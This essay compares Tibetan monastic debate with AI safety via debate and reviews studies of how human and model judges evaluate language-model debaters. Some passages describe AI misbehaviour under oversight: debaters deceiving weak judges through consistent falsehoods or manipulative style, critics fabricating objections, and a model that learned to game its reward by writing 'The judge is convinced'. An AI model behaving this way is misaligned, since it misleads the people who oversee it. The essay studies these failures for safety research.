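Chapa argued for the Svātantrika position, though he did not use the name. Hugon (2023), in *Who is the proponent of Candrakīrti portrayed by Phya pa*, reconstructs the dispute from Chapa's attack on "Candrakīrti and others". This source is hostile, and some of its technical terms do not appear in Candrakīrti's works. Hugon thinks Chapa probably took them from Candrakīrti's Tibetan followers or from an earlier critic. Chapa may also have debated Jayānanda of Kashmir, a supporter of Candrakīrti, but Śākya Chokden, writing three centuries later, reported this as hearsay.

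The disputed method is easiest to follow in an argument against Sāṃkhya, a Hindu school that held that effects already exist in their causes. On this theory, a pot exists in the lump of clay before the potter starts work, although it is not yet manifest. Sāṃkhya philosophers also thought the pot had to arise. The Madhyamaka critic says it follows from their theory that the pot in the clay does not need to arise, because it already exists.

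The Sāṃkhya philosopher agrees that a finished pot in front of him does not need to arise, but says that the pot in the clay is different. The critic replies that if existing makes arising unnecessary for the finished pot, it must do so for the pot in the clay too. The Sāṃkhya philosopher answers that the finished pot is manifest and the pot in the clay is not. The critic objects that this distinction assumes what the Sāṃkhya philosopher has to prove, since a Buddhist does not accept that the clay contains an unmanifest pot.

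By asking for proof, the critic departs from the method, because he is now testing whether the Sāṃkhya position is true rather than whether it is consistent. He had set out to find a conflict among his opponent's own views, and the distinction between manifest and unmanifest pots is one of those views. If that distinction is coherent, it removes the conflict, whether or not a Buddhist believes it.

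The best argument for the Prāsaṅgika side is that two people may disagree too deeply to share any premises. An independent proof needs a subject that both parties recognise. If one of them believes that pots exist by their own nature and the other believes that nothing does, they do not have the same pot in mind. A Madhyamaka thinker who offered a proof about the pot would seem to accept that it exists by its own nature. He can instead draw a consequence from his opponent's view of the pot without accepting that view. Candrakīrti's supporters added that an independent proof is unnecessary, because the opponent has a reason to abandon his mistaken belief once he sees that it conflicts with his other beliefs. They quoted a verse in which Nāgārjuna says that he has no thesis, and therefore no fault.

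Bhāviveka, a Svātantrika, complained that refuting a view without offering one's own leaves the opponent in doubt. Chapa's version is more precise. When the argument about the pot is over, the Sāṃkhya philosopher may give up the claim that the pot exists in the clay, as the critic hopes. But he could instead reject the principle that what already exists has no need to arise, or keep that principle and decide that pots never arise. He might also have no idea which of his beliefs to change. Hugon explains that, unless something establishes the other premises, Chapa would say the critic has refuted his opponent but not any particular tenet.

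In a survey of philosophical schools that Hugon quotes, Chapa also argues that if what the opponent accepts is true, he should not have to give it up, and if it is false, it cannot be used to refute anything. This goes too far, because statements can be inconsistent whether each of them is true or false, and it is useful to find that out. His more modest point still holds, because knowing that a set of statements is inconsistent does not show which of them to reject.

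Chapa's student Mabja Changchub Tsöndrü (died 1185), who went on to study with Candrakīrti's supporters, took a middle position. He agreed that Madhyamaka thinkers have no thesis about ultimate reality, but he allowed them to hold theses about ordinary matters as long as they supported these by means of knowledge that the world or their opponent acknowledges.

In an AI debate, the critic and the judge could follow different sides of this dispute. A critic can usefully work from the other debater's premises, even if the two models share no accepted facts. But the judge has to decide whether an answer is correct, so she needs independently established premises, as the Svātantrikas demanded. Without any, she can tell that a position has failed but not which part of it was wrong.

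### How much a contradiction shows

Refuting a position by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it is called reductio ad absurdum in Western logic. In mathematics it can give certainty, because every premise except one is an axiom or a proven theorem, so the remaining one must be false. In a debate, all the premises may be open to doubt, and the judge has to decide how much the unacceptable conclusion counts against each one.

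Suppose an AI debater defends the claim that a steelworks closed for good in 2019. Under questioning, the debater also accepts that this steelworks makes all the steel a certain shipyard receives, and that the shipyard has received steel made in 2021. Before noticing the conflict, the judge gives the closure claim a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the supply claim 30 per cent and the delivery claim 5 per cent, and treats these chances as independent.

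The chance that all three statements are true is then 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent. Once she sees that they conflict, she can rule this out and consider only the remaining 40 per cent, in which at least one statement is false. The supply claim had a 30 per cent chance of being false, so that chance is now 30 out of 40, or about 75 per cent. The chance that the steelworks did not close in 2019 has risen from 10 to only 25 per cent. In a Tibetan debate this defender would have lost because it contradicted its root thesis, even though the thesis is still probably true.

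The judge can do better if she can check one of the statements. The table gives the chance that each statement is false, depending on what she finds. Rows can add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one statement may be false.

| What the judge knows | Closure | Supply claim | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| The three statements conflict | 25% | 75% | 12% |
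| They conflict, and the delivery took place | 27% | 81% | 0% |
| They conflict, and the supply claim is true | 69% | 0% | 34% |
| They conflict, and the supply claim is false | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| They conflict, and the other two statements are true | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The judge should investigate the supply claim, because if it is true, the steelworks probably did not close in 2019, and if it is false, the contradiction gives her no reason to doubt the closure. The delivery may be the easiest statement to check, since the shipyard should have a receipt, but confirming it hardly changes her view of the closure. A judge who can check only one premise should usually choose the one she trusts least.

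The number of commitments involved also affects how strongly a contradiction counts against the thesis. Suppose that a debater accepts twenty statements, including its thesis, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false. If the judge learns only that the twenty cannot all be true, the chance that the thesis is false rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. If she learns that the thesis and two particular statements cannot all be true, it rises to about 35 per cent. An AI challenger that claims to have found a contradiction should therefore have to name the smallest set of commitments that produces it. If the thesis is not in that set, the contradiction is no evidence against it.

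### Consistent falsehoods and careless truths

A debater can also avoid contradiction while being wrong about everything. In the stock example, the losing defender thinks that sound is permanent and that it is produced. For Buddhists, only the first belief is mistaken. A defender who thinks that sound is permanent and not produced is wrong on both points, but he can accept the consequence that sound is not produced and still maintain that it is permanent.

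An AI debater could likewise learn in training to deny a true statement if challengers keep showing that it conflicts with the debater's false answer. Questioning makes this harder, because every new falsehood has to fit with everything the debater has already said. But a capable model with a good memory may manage that, especially on a subject where the judge can check very little.

The opposite case is a defender who is right but careless. Suppose he correctly says that whales are not fish, but also agrees without thinking that all sea animals are fish. The challenger only needs to point out that whales are sea animals, and the defender has to contradict himself even though his thesis is true.

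Chapa's own writings contain a technique that can exploit such carelessness. Hugon calls it argument by parallels. The critic answers a claim with a different claim of the same form, waits for the opponent to attack it, and then uses each attack against the original claim. In her example, a biologist maintains that all aquatic animals are fish, and the critic responds that all scholars of Buddhist texts are Japanese. When the biologist objects that Hugon is such a scholar but isn't Japanese, the critic makes the same kind of objection to the original claim by pointing out that whales are aquatic but aren't fish.

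Here the method exposes a false claim, but Hugon notes that the critic can also win because the opponent has argued badly. For example, a defender claims, correctly, that all mammals have hearts, and the critic answers that all metals conduct electricity. If the defender objects that nobody has tested every piece of metal, the critic can reply that nobody has examined every mammal. The defender then loses because of his own bad argument, and the critic never has to say anything false about mammals.

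A challenger who may use only premises the defender has accepted cannot win by asserting falsehoods. This is an advantage for AI debate, since an invented statistic can easily mislead a judge who cannot look it up. Under this restriction, the challenger would have to get the defender to accept the false premise, and the defender has every reason to reject it. The challenger can still ask misleading questions or claim a contradiction where there is none. Sakya Pandita's rules penalised such false claims. *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026) reports that a challenger who presented something as a fault when it was not one could lose the debate for it. An AI protocol could adopt this rule, but the judge would need to be able to recognise a false charge.

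Whether a debater is consistent doesn't settle whether their claim is true. Consistency is a good guide to truth only when something outside the debaters' control fixes some of the premises, such as an observation, a calculation the judge can repeat, or a passage in a document that both models must quote accurately. In Tibetan debate, scripture also fixes some of the premises.

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues had premises of this kind, because the players chose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. A liar that had committed to a false digit therefore had to fit it to real pixels, including ones its opponent had chosen to make this difficult. This may be why the commitment rule helped the honest player so much. If the players had been free to invent pixels, the same rule would have favoured whichever player was better at staying consistent.

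## Who decides, and what a win shows

In the debate about the mountain, the challenger announced his own victory and nobody had to confirm it. Some earlier Tibetan logicians expected closer supervision. Chumigpa, a thirteenth-century scholar linked with Sangpu monastery, wanted three referees at a debate in addition to the defender and challenger. Settling a debate his way requires a good deal of knowledge about its subject, whereas in the Geluk courtyard it may be enough to notice a contradiction. This makes Geluk debate an attractive model for AI debate, where the judge often knows less than either debater, but a verdict that takes so little skill to reach also establishes less.

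### Three referees and seven steps

Chapa's surviving works explain what debaters should say to each other, but not how anyone wins, and his account of the participants doesn't include a referee. His pupil Tsangnagpa added a referee who steps in only when the debaters disagree. Chumigpa then divided the role among three people. Hugon, writing in the *Journal of the International Association of Buddhist Studies*, thinks one repeated what the debaters had said, one made the decision, and one signalled points of defeat, the mistakes for which a debater can lose.

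She also reconstructs the order of a debate from Chumigpa's account:

1. The defender agrees to put forward a thesis.
2. The challenger asks him for it, for example by asking whether sound is permanent or impermanent.
3. The defender states his thesis, that sound is impermanent.
4. The challenger asks for his reason.
5. The defender gives a proof: whatever is produced is impermanent, like a pot, and sound is produced.
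6. If the proof is faulty, the challenger refutes it.
7. If the refutation is faulty, the defender rejects it.

In step 4, the challenger asks for the reason. Some critics objected that Indian debaters did not do this. Chumigpa answered with a passage from the Indian commentator Dharmottara, in which Buddhists ask a Sāṃkhya philosopher why he says that the self exists. Two centuries later, Shākya Chokden had the challenger also ask whether the reason passes the three tests for a good reason. The defender then had to rule out the possible faults under each test. Shākya Chokden also let the challenger refute an obviously mistaken thesis without waiting for the proof.

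Chumigpa's defender has to prove his thesis, unlike the defender in the mountain debate, so the referee who decides must judge whether the proof is sound. If the debaters dispute whether everything produced is impermanent, he needs to know something about the subject to rule. The referee who repeats the statements needs only a good memory. In an AI debate, software could do this job by listing each debater's commitments. The judge would no longer have to search a long transcript, but her decision would be just as hard.

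Hugon warns that these texts set out how debates ought to go and are poor evidence of how Tibetans debated at the time. They do not show whether any monastery ever assembled three referees.

### How a debater loses

The doctrine of points of defeat came from India, where rival schools recognised as many as twenty-two. Hugon explains that Dharmakīrti, in his treatise on debate, the *Vādanyāya*, replaced these case-by-case lists with a general rule. Sakya Pandita followed him and counted four points of defeat. A defender loses by leaving out part of his proof or by adding something that is not part of it. A challenger loses by missing a fault in the proof or by alleging one that is not there.

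The rule against additions is stricter than it sounds, and few language models would satisfy it. Some Indian logicians used a five-part proof that opened with the thesis and repeated it as the conclusion. Dharmakīrti gave both statements as examples of useless additions that could lose the defender the debate.

Other Tibetans preferred longer lists. Tsangnagpa had ten points of defeat, a later author had nineteen, and Tsurton, one of Sakya Pandita's teachers, had sixteen, which Jamtsho sets out in full. Fifteen of Tsurton's points come from five duties. The defender has to state a thesis and prove it, the challenger has to ask questions and point out faults, and the referee has to judge. A participant can fail in each duty by not doing it, doing it wrongly, or doing it where the context does not call for it. The sixteenth point, not paying attention, applies to everyone.

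Many of these rules assume a knowledgeable referee. Anyone can see that a debater has failed to state a thesis or give a reason. But to penalise a challenger for missing a fault, the referee must notice a fault that neither debater has mentioned, and a judge who could do that reliably would have little need for the debate. An AI protocol with a weak judge could therefore borrow the penalties for silence, but not the penalty for missing a fault.

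The rules can also leave a debate without a winner. Suppose the defender gives a bad reason and the challenger attacks it for a fault it does not have. Each has committed a point of defeat, so neither seems to deserve the win. According to Jamtsho, Sakya Pandita understood Dharmakīrti to mean that a debate has a winner only when the debaters' own merits and faults decide it, so a win by lies or trickery does not count. This is a good principle, but it does not protect against tricks the referee fails to notice.

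Tsangnagpa defined a correct proof as one that brings the opponent to understand the thesis, so a proof fails if the opponent is stupid or not paying attention. The defender does not lose in that case, because the fault is the opponent's. AI debate makes no such allowance for the judge. Her verdict decides which debater gets the reward, so a debater with a sound argument loses if she cannot follow it.

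Tsurton counted the referee among those who can lose, though he admitted that the treatises did not mention any points of defeat for referees. Sakya Pandita objected that the idea would have absurd results. Jamtsho takes this to mean that a referee who can lose needs a second referee to judge him, who needs a third, and so on. But Jamtsho also asks why someone who has agreed to judge should escape all censure for judging badly.

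AI researchers can avoid the regress in experiments by checking a judge's verdict against an answer key instead of appointing another judge. But a judge who does well in these experiments may do badly on questions that have no answer key.

### The courtyard without a referee

Geluk courtyard debates have no formal referee. Dreyfus suggests this is because the challenger tries to expose a direct contradiction in what the defender has said, which people can notice without any special skill. Indian debates, by contrast, followed formal criteria that a witness could apply.

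The challenger does some of the work that Chumigpa gave to referees, since he keeps track of the defender's commitments and signals faults. When he thinks an answer is false, he circles the defender's head three times with his right hand and screams, "These are the three circles." In a geshe examination he may grab the defender's hat and circle his head with that instead. But the challenger is not neutral, and an onlooker who does not know the subject learns from this display only that he is confident or wants to look confident.

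No judge decides who won. This isn't a problem when the defender contradicts himself, but Dreyfus says that no other outcome has a formal test. If the challenger drives the defender into saying something ridiculous, no rule defines what counts as ridiculous. If neither makes progress, the debate ends in stalemate. A defender who argues very well for a surprising view, such as that some things are permanent, may seem to have won, but no rule makes him the winner. In all these cases, the participants and listeners judge for themselves and often disagree.

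Sometimes the challenger runs out of arguments. In a formal debate he may stand speechless in front of a large audience for a couple of minutes, until the abbot or the disciplinarian puts an end to it. Most challengers manage to stammer a few random consequences. Everyone can see that they are stuck, even though they have not formally lost.

The judge of an AI debate would not have this clue. A language model that has run out of good arguments can keep producing fluent bad ones. The judge would have to realise that the model's questions were no longer leading anywhere, which takes more understanding than noticing a silence.

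The formal test is also one-sided. A challenger can pass it by producing a contradiction, but a defender can only avoid failing it, and may do so only because the challenger asked the wrong questions.

### Textbooks and quotations

A challenger can build a contradiction only from premises the defender accepts. Many of these come from the debate manuals that each Geluk college uses as textbooks. Newland explains that most manuals go through a series of topics, and on each one the author refutes other views, sets out his own definitions, and then answers objections. The written debates follow the same rules as the spoken ones, and students memorise long passages to use in the courtyard. Members of a college therefore share a stock of arguments as well as definitions.

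Monks from different colleges share less, and they usually argue about what they don't share. Loseling and Gomang, two colleges at Drepung, use different manuals and argue over differences so fine that Newland hesitates to call them philosophical. Each monk upholds his own college's manual, so a defender from Loseling and one from Gomang could defend incompatible theses without either contradicting himself, even though at least one thesis would be false. Newland adds that monks disagree about how much authority a manual has. Many treat theirs as unassailable truth, while others accept it provisionally, as a tool for further inquiry.

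A challenger who cannot make his point by argument alone may quote a text. For example, he may cite Tsongkhapa or the college's manual to prove that compassion is the loving wish for beings to be free from suffering. Monks often argue this way, although Dreyfus points out that it breaks a basic rule of Buddhist logic. A quotation is not supposed to prove anything that people can establish by other means.

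Monks do not give their teachers' word this authority. A monk who says that something is true because his teacher said so more or less admits that he cannot think for himself. Classmates choose their own teachers, who often hold conflicting views.

Quotations are also weaker than they look, because the defender can accept the words and reinterpret them. Newland translates a good example from the Gomang manual by Jamyang Shepa (1648–1721). It concerns Candrakīrti's phrase "worldly convention", which refers to the way people ordinarily take things to be. Taktsang, a critic from the Sakya school, thought that yogis had conventions of their own. Jamyang Shepa responds by quoting a passage in which Candrakīrti says that "worldly" is only a description and does not imply that there is also an unworldly kind of convention.

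Candrakīrti immediately qualifies this remark by adding that in one way the unworldly does exist, and gives the example of people whose sight is distorted by jaundice or eye disease. Jamyang Shepa takes the first remark to rule out special conventions for yogis, and the second to set aside the perceptions of people with damaged senses. He may be right, but a reader would need to know Candrakīrti well to be sure, and Newland says that many scholars have passed over the first remark.

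AI debates have the same difficulty whenever the debaters quote from a document, as they did in Michael and colleagues' experiment with science fiction stories. A judge can confirm that a sentence appears in the document but may not be able to tell whether the debater has interpreted it fairly. She should at least see the lines around it. Anyone who saw only Candrakīrti's first remark would not know that it needed explaining.

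### Inquiry or education

What a win shows also depends on what the debaters were trying to do. Dharmakīrti described debate as an investigation of the truth, which Hugon regards as an important change from earlier Indian theory. Sakya Pandita took this as his standard and scorned people who debated with no doctrine to uphold, challenging each other over a definition or a scrap of text. In a translation Hugon quotes, he calls this "the debate by which a childish person tests his knowledge".

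A student who loses a debate while defending a definition he has merely memorised has shown that he does not understand it well, but the definition itself may still be good. To test the definition, someone would have to defend it with the best arguments available, which is more likely if the defender believes it or has something to lose.

Still, inquiry and education are hard to separate, even in the Indian sources. In the *Vādanyāya*, Dharmakīrti treats a master and disciple as a pair of debaters. Tsangnagpa disagreed and rejected one definition of the debaters because it would have included masters and disciples. Hugon thinks debate as Chapa describes it can hardly be a quest for truth, because the defender must already know that his thesis is true.

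Chapa's description fits one part of AI debate rather well. The method's developers hope at least one debater can find the right answer and the judge will learn it from the exchange. But Chapa's defender wants his listener to reach the truth, while an AI debater may be arguing for a falsehood.

Sakya Pandita also wrote that worldly people think of victory and defeat as gaining and losing rank, while the wise think of them as adopting and giving up philosophical views. By the second standard, a debate succeeds when the loser abandons a mistake. In an AI debate where each model has to defend an assigned answer, neither can concede, so only the judge's change of mind matters.

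Geluk teachers have mostly been more relaxed about winning. Dreyfus recalls that his own teachers regretted how much the monks cared about immediate results, and advised them to treat debate as an exercise and be open to being shown wrong. In twelve years of practice, he saw some monks use debate to settle old scores, but only rarely. He says that a good defender can give his listeners insight into the topic without weakening his position. A debate can therefore be worthwhile for everyone who hears it even if none of them can tell which side was right.

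### What researchers have measured

Psychologists and neuroscientists have started to look for evidence that debate trains monks to reason. For *Inter-brain Synchronization in the Practice of Tibetan Monastic Debate*, van Vugt, Pollock and colleagues (2020) used scalp sensors to record both debaters' brain activity at Sera Jey, a monastery in India with more than 1,800 monks. Their exploratory study covered 26 debates, and a more controlled one covered 54. In the second study, each pair spent ten minutes establishing the textual basis of a topic and then fifteen minutes looking for inconsistencies in each other's reasoning.

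In both studies, a slow brain rhythm at the front of the head grew stronger as the debate went on. The increase tended to be larger in experienced monks. Other researchers have associated this rhythm with absorption in a task. Another rhythm was more closely synchronised between the two debaters when they agreed than when they disagreed. The evidence for this difference was weak in the exploratory study and strong in the larger one.

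These results provide very little evidence about whether debate improves reasoning. Van Vugt and colleagues did not measure how well the monks argued, and they acknowledge that the first rhythm may reflect effort instead of absorption. They also compared beginners with experienced monks at a single point in time. The experienced monks had spent more years living in a monastery as well as debating, and they may have differed from the beginners from the start. This last possibility is a serious one because so many monks in the old monasteries gave up their studies before the end.

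Shared background may affect how hard debaters have to concentrate. Monks said they had to concentrate harder against opponents from another class, whose strategies they could not predict. The rhythm associated with absorption did rise about two and a half times as steeply in those debates. This exploratory result comes from a small part of the data, and van Vugt and colleagues say it needs replication.

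The study also contains some evidence about how easily observers can follow a debate, although it was not designed to test this. It compared periods of agreement and disagreement, which observers had to identify. A monk who knew debate well pressed a button as he watched, and at least two other raters later marked the periods on video. Only about half of his button presses fell within a period that at least one of these raters had marked, and about a fifth within a period that all of them had marked. One rater saw agreement while another saw disagreement in only 0.7 per cent of the rated time.

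As van Vugt and colleagues explain, the raters had to guess what the debaters were thinking. A defender who asks "why?" expresses doubt, but deciding when doubt becomes disagreement takes judgement. A direct contradiction should be easier to spot, so these figures do not refute Dreyfus's claim that spotting one takes no special skill, but they are a reason to test it. A researcher could show recorded debates to monks and outsiders and ask each to mark where the defender contradicts himself.

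A commenter on Riegl and van Vugt's work asked a related question, whether this kind of training makes people better at detecting contradictions. No published study seems to have answered it. The closest is a set of tests in Moye's doctoral thesis, *Cultural Ripples and Brain Waves* (2023). Moye expected monks to do well on tasks involving logic, complex working memory and memory for associations, but Western students did better than both novices and experienced monks.

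This could mean that skill in debate does not carry over to other kinds of reasoning, or that the tests favour people who have spent their lives taking tests. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Moye himself questions whether the tests are fair across cultures.

In *Transformative Power of Monastic Debate and Analytical Meditation*, van Vugt and Mishra use questionnaires translated into Tibetan to study how debate affects emotion regulation. *Effect of Contemplative Monastic Debate Practice on Emotion Regulation and Experience* examines beginners who were not monks at a month-long winter retreat. Emotional control may well help a debater, but none of this research measures whether the winning side is usually right, which is what matters most to the overseer of an AI system.

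### An easier verdict and its costs

Tibetan debate nevertheless suggests a way to lower the skill that the judge of an AI debate needs. A protocol could ask her only whether the defender has contradicted itself, not which side is right. If the debaters must use fixed wording, she can check by comparing the defender's two answers to the same consequence, and a simple program could do this for her. This proposal is an inference from the Tibetan rules.

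One drawback is that many debates would have no verdict. Suppose a developer has 200 reports, half of them correct, and an AI debater defends each one. Suppose also that the challenger produces a contradiction in 40 of the debates about incorrect reports and 10 of those about correct ones. A contradiction is then good evidence that a report is incorrect, since 80 per cent of the 50 reports that fail are incorrect. But 150 reports survive, and 60 of these are incorrect. A judge who accepted every surviving report would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

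The developer could pay for a more expensive check of the 150 survivors, or let the judge decide those debates using her own understanding of the arguments. In the second case, her skill matters again in three debates out of four. The developer could also count survival as a win, but in training this would reward defenders for saying as little as possible.

The number of undecided debates also depends on how many premises the debaters share. AI models have no college manual, but a developer could require both debaters to accept a substitute, such as a company's audited accounts. This would make contradictions easier to produce and to check. But if the accounts were wrong, a debater who said so would lose for telling the truth. AI debaters should probably be as free to deny a shared premise as Tibetan defenders are, though each denial would remove a premise the judge had been relying on.

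Words with more than one sense cause a different problem. Suppose an AI debater says that a company made a profit in 2025, and later says that it made a loss that year. A judge who looks only for contradictions would rule against the debater, but the two statements could both be true. The company may have earned more from its business than it spent running it, which accountants call an operating profit, and then lost money overall after paying interest on its debts, which they call a net loss.

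A dishonest debater could offer the same excuse for two statements that really do conflict. To tell the difference, the judge would have to know some accounting, which the easier verdict was supposed to make unnecessary. If she asked the debater to point to both figures in the accounts, she would only have to find two numbers. But this works because accountants have already given the two kinds of profit separate names and separate lines, which nobody has done for the meanings of "safe" or "fair".

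## How well weak judges use AI debates

Judges in AI debates usually have to decide which debater is right. If they do this badly, asking them only whether a debater has contradicted itself is worth the drawbacks. Researchers have measured how well people and language models decide who is right. In most of their experiments, the debaters were language models told to argue but not trained to debate.

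### People judging unfamiliar claims

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer the false statement.

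Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, and roughly half of them were wrong. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, without seeing its opponent's text for the same turn. Finally, the participants chose again. The study had 507 participants across five versions, including one that used consultancy instead of debate.

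The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent comes from the basic version, in which 38 of 92 people chose the true statement before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. In the consultancy group, which heard a single persuasive expert, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in the debate group.

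The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028), but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. With only 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The debate group also started below 50 per cent, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some mistakes than that it makes people reliable judges.

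Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But their comparison with guessing gave p = 1.0 after they corrected for the number of tests, and the plausible range for the group's accuracy is 49 to 67 per cent, so the experiment has not shown that the benefit carries over. This matters for oversight because nobody can hold a debate about every claim in a model's output.

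### What people already believe

Debate seemed to help both people who started with a true belief about the topic and people who started with a false one. Accuracy on the specific statements rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 44.4 per cent in the second, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. More than half of the second group were still wrong after the debate.

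People with mistaken views gained less in Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent overall. People with mainstream beliefs judging COVID-19 claims improved most, by up to 15.2 per cent. Sceptics who had initially misjudged claims improved by 4.7 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that people hold opinions about a pandemic more firmly than opinions about supersonic aircraft.

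Asking judges for their beliefs beforehand also keeps researchers from crediting debate with what the judges already knew. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to help. It drew attention to a strategy in which people rely on their own knowledge when they know the answer. A judge who does this can score well on familiar questions without learning anything from the protocol.

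### Style and evidence

A judge who weighs a whole transcript may respond to how the debaters write as well as to what they show. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or exploit the reader's first impressions. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

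The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Switching the rewriting from one side to the other would therefore change a suspect's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The four styles had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical padding or jargon may have a smaller effect.

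The models in this study used the tricks because the researchers told them to. Models can also learn such tricks during training, without being told to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

Participants who correctly identified the side with the manipulated style were less likely to choose it (48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else), but only 88 participants identified it.

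People were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap. The order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories, and the culprits in the first pair may have been easier to spot.

Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. This is a reason to test protocols that point the judge to something specific. It doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since careful readers may both notice such evidence and reason better.

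### Why hidden texts made debate look better

Early experiments produced conflicting results on whether debate helps, partly because their judges had different information. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Carro and colleagues attribute this to short debates without full access to information. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates about stories that only the debaters could read in full. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the stories from the judges, but used language models as debaters, and found that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues then tested debate in 2024 on mathematics, code and logic problems that judges could see in full, and found little benefit over letting the judge answer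 directly. Hiding the text makes debate look better because a debater can help just by quoting the decisive passage, which the judge could have found herself if she had been able to read the story. The overseer of a very capable model may instead have all the evidence but be unable to work out what it means.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance (p = .068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

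Most of these judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. To make the test harder, the researchers told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly measure which instruction a model follows. The results were again mixed. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 became even less accurate, falling from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

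*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a clearer account of when a model benefits. Its judges could see the whole task, either a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree. The weaker judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and tried five pairings of debater and judge.

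They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, two of the three researchers behind this study, had found no meaningful advantage for debate on similar tasks. The judges in that earlier study did just as well when the researchers removed all the speeches.

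Two conditions explained the difference between the pairings. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the new judge needed less help.

The researchers had another model, Claude Opus, review the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether judges had checked the critics' claims. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done their own checking in at least 91 per cent of the debates reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates. With a critic present, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. No person verified Opus's assessments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop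 for gpt-oss-20B is large.

### Two kinds of mistake

A judge can endorse a wrong answer or reject a right one. The first mistake is usually worse when verdicts serve as rewards, because it rewards a model for bad work. The table gives each mistake as a percentage of all the judge's verdicts. The last column gives the share of the critic's decisions in which it objected to a correct answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls these fabricated objections.

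| Judge and task | Endorsed a wrong answer: consultancy → debate | Rejected a right answer: consultancy → debate | Critic's fabricated objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 10.7 |

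In the first three rows, debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. A consultant gives the judge reasons to accept an answer, while a critic can also give it a reason to reject one. The critics missed real flaws more often than they invented flaws, and they endorsed wrong answers in 7 to 20 per cent of their decisions.

The rates of fabricated objections look low because critics agreed with most answers, but they are higher as a share of the objections made. The critic paired with Qwen3-4B objected to about 33 per cent of all answers, and about a third of the answers it objected to were correct. For the critic paired with Gemini 3 Flash, only about 3 per cent of the answers it objected to were correct. A judge who trusted every objection would do well with the second critic but badly with the first.

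Further argument did not help the judges sort good objections from bad ones. Almost all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals did not measurably change the score. The researchers note that rebuttals might still help in training, which they did not test.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Asking several unreliable judges instead of one helps when they make different mistakes. If three people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. But if a misleading argument leaves each of them right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 35 per cent of the time, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely.

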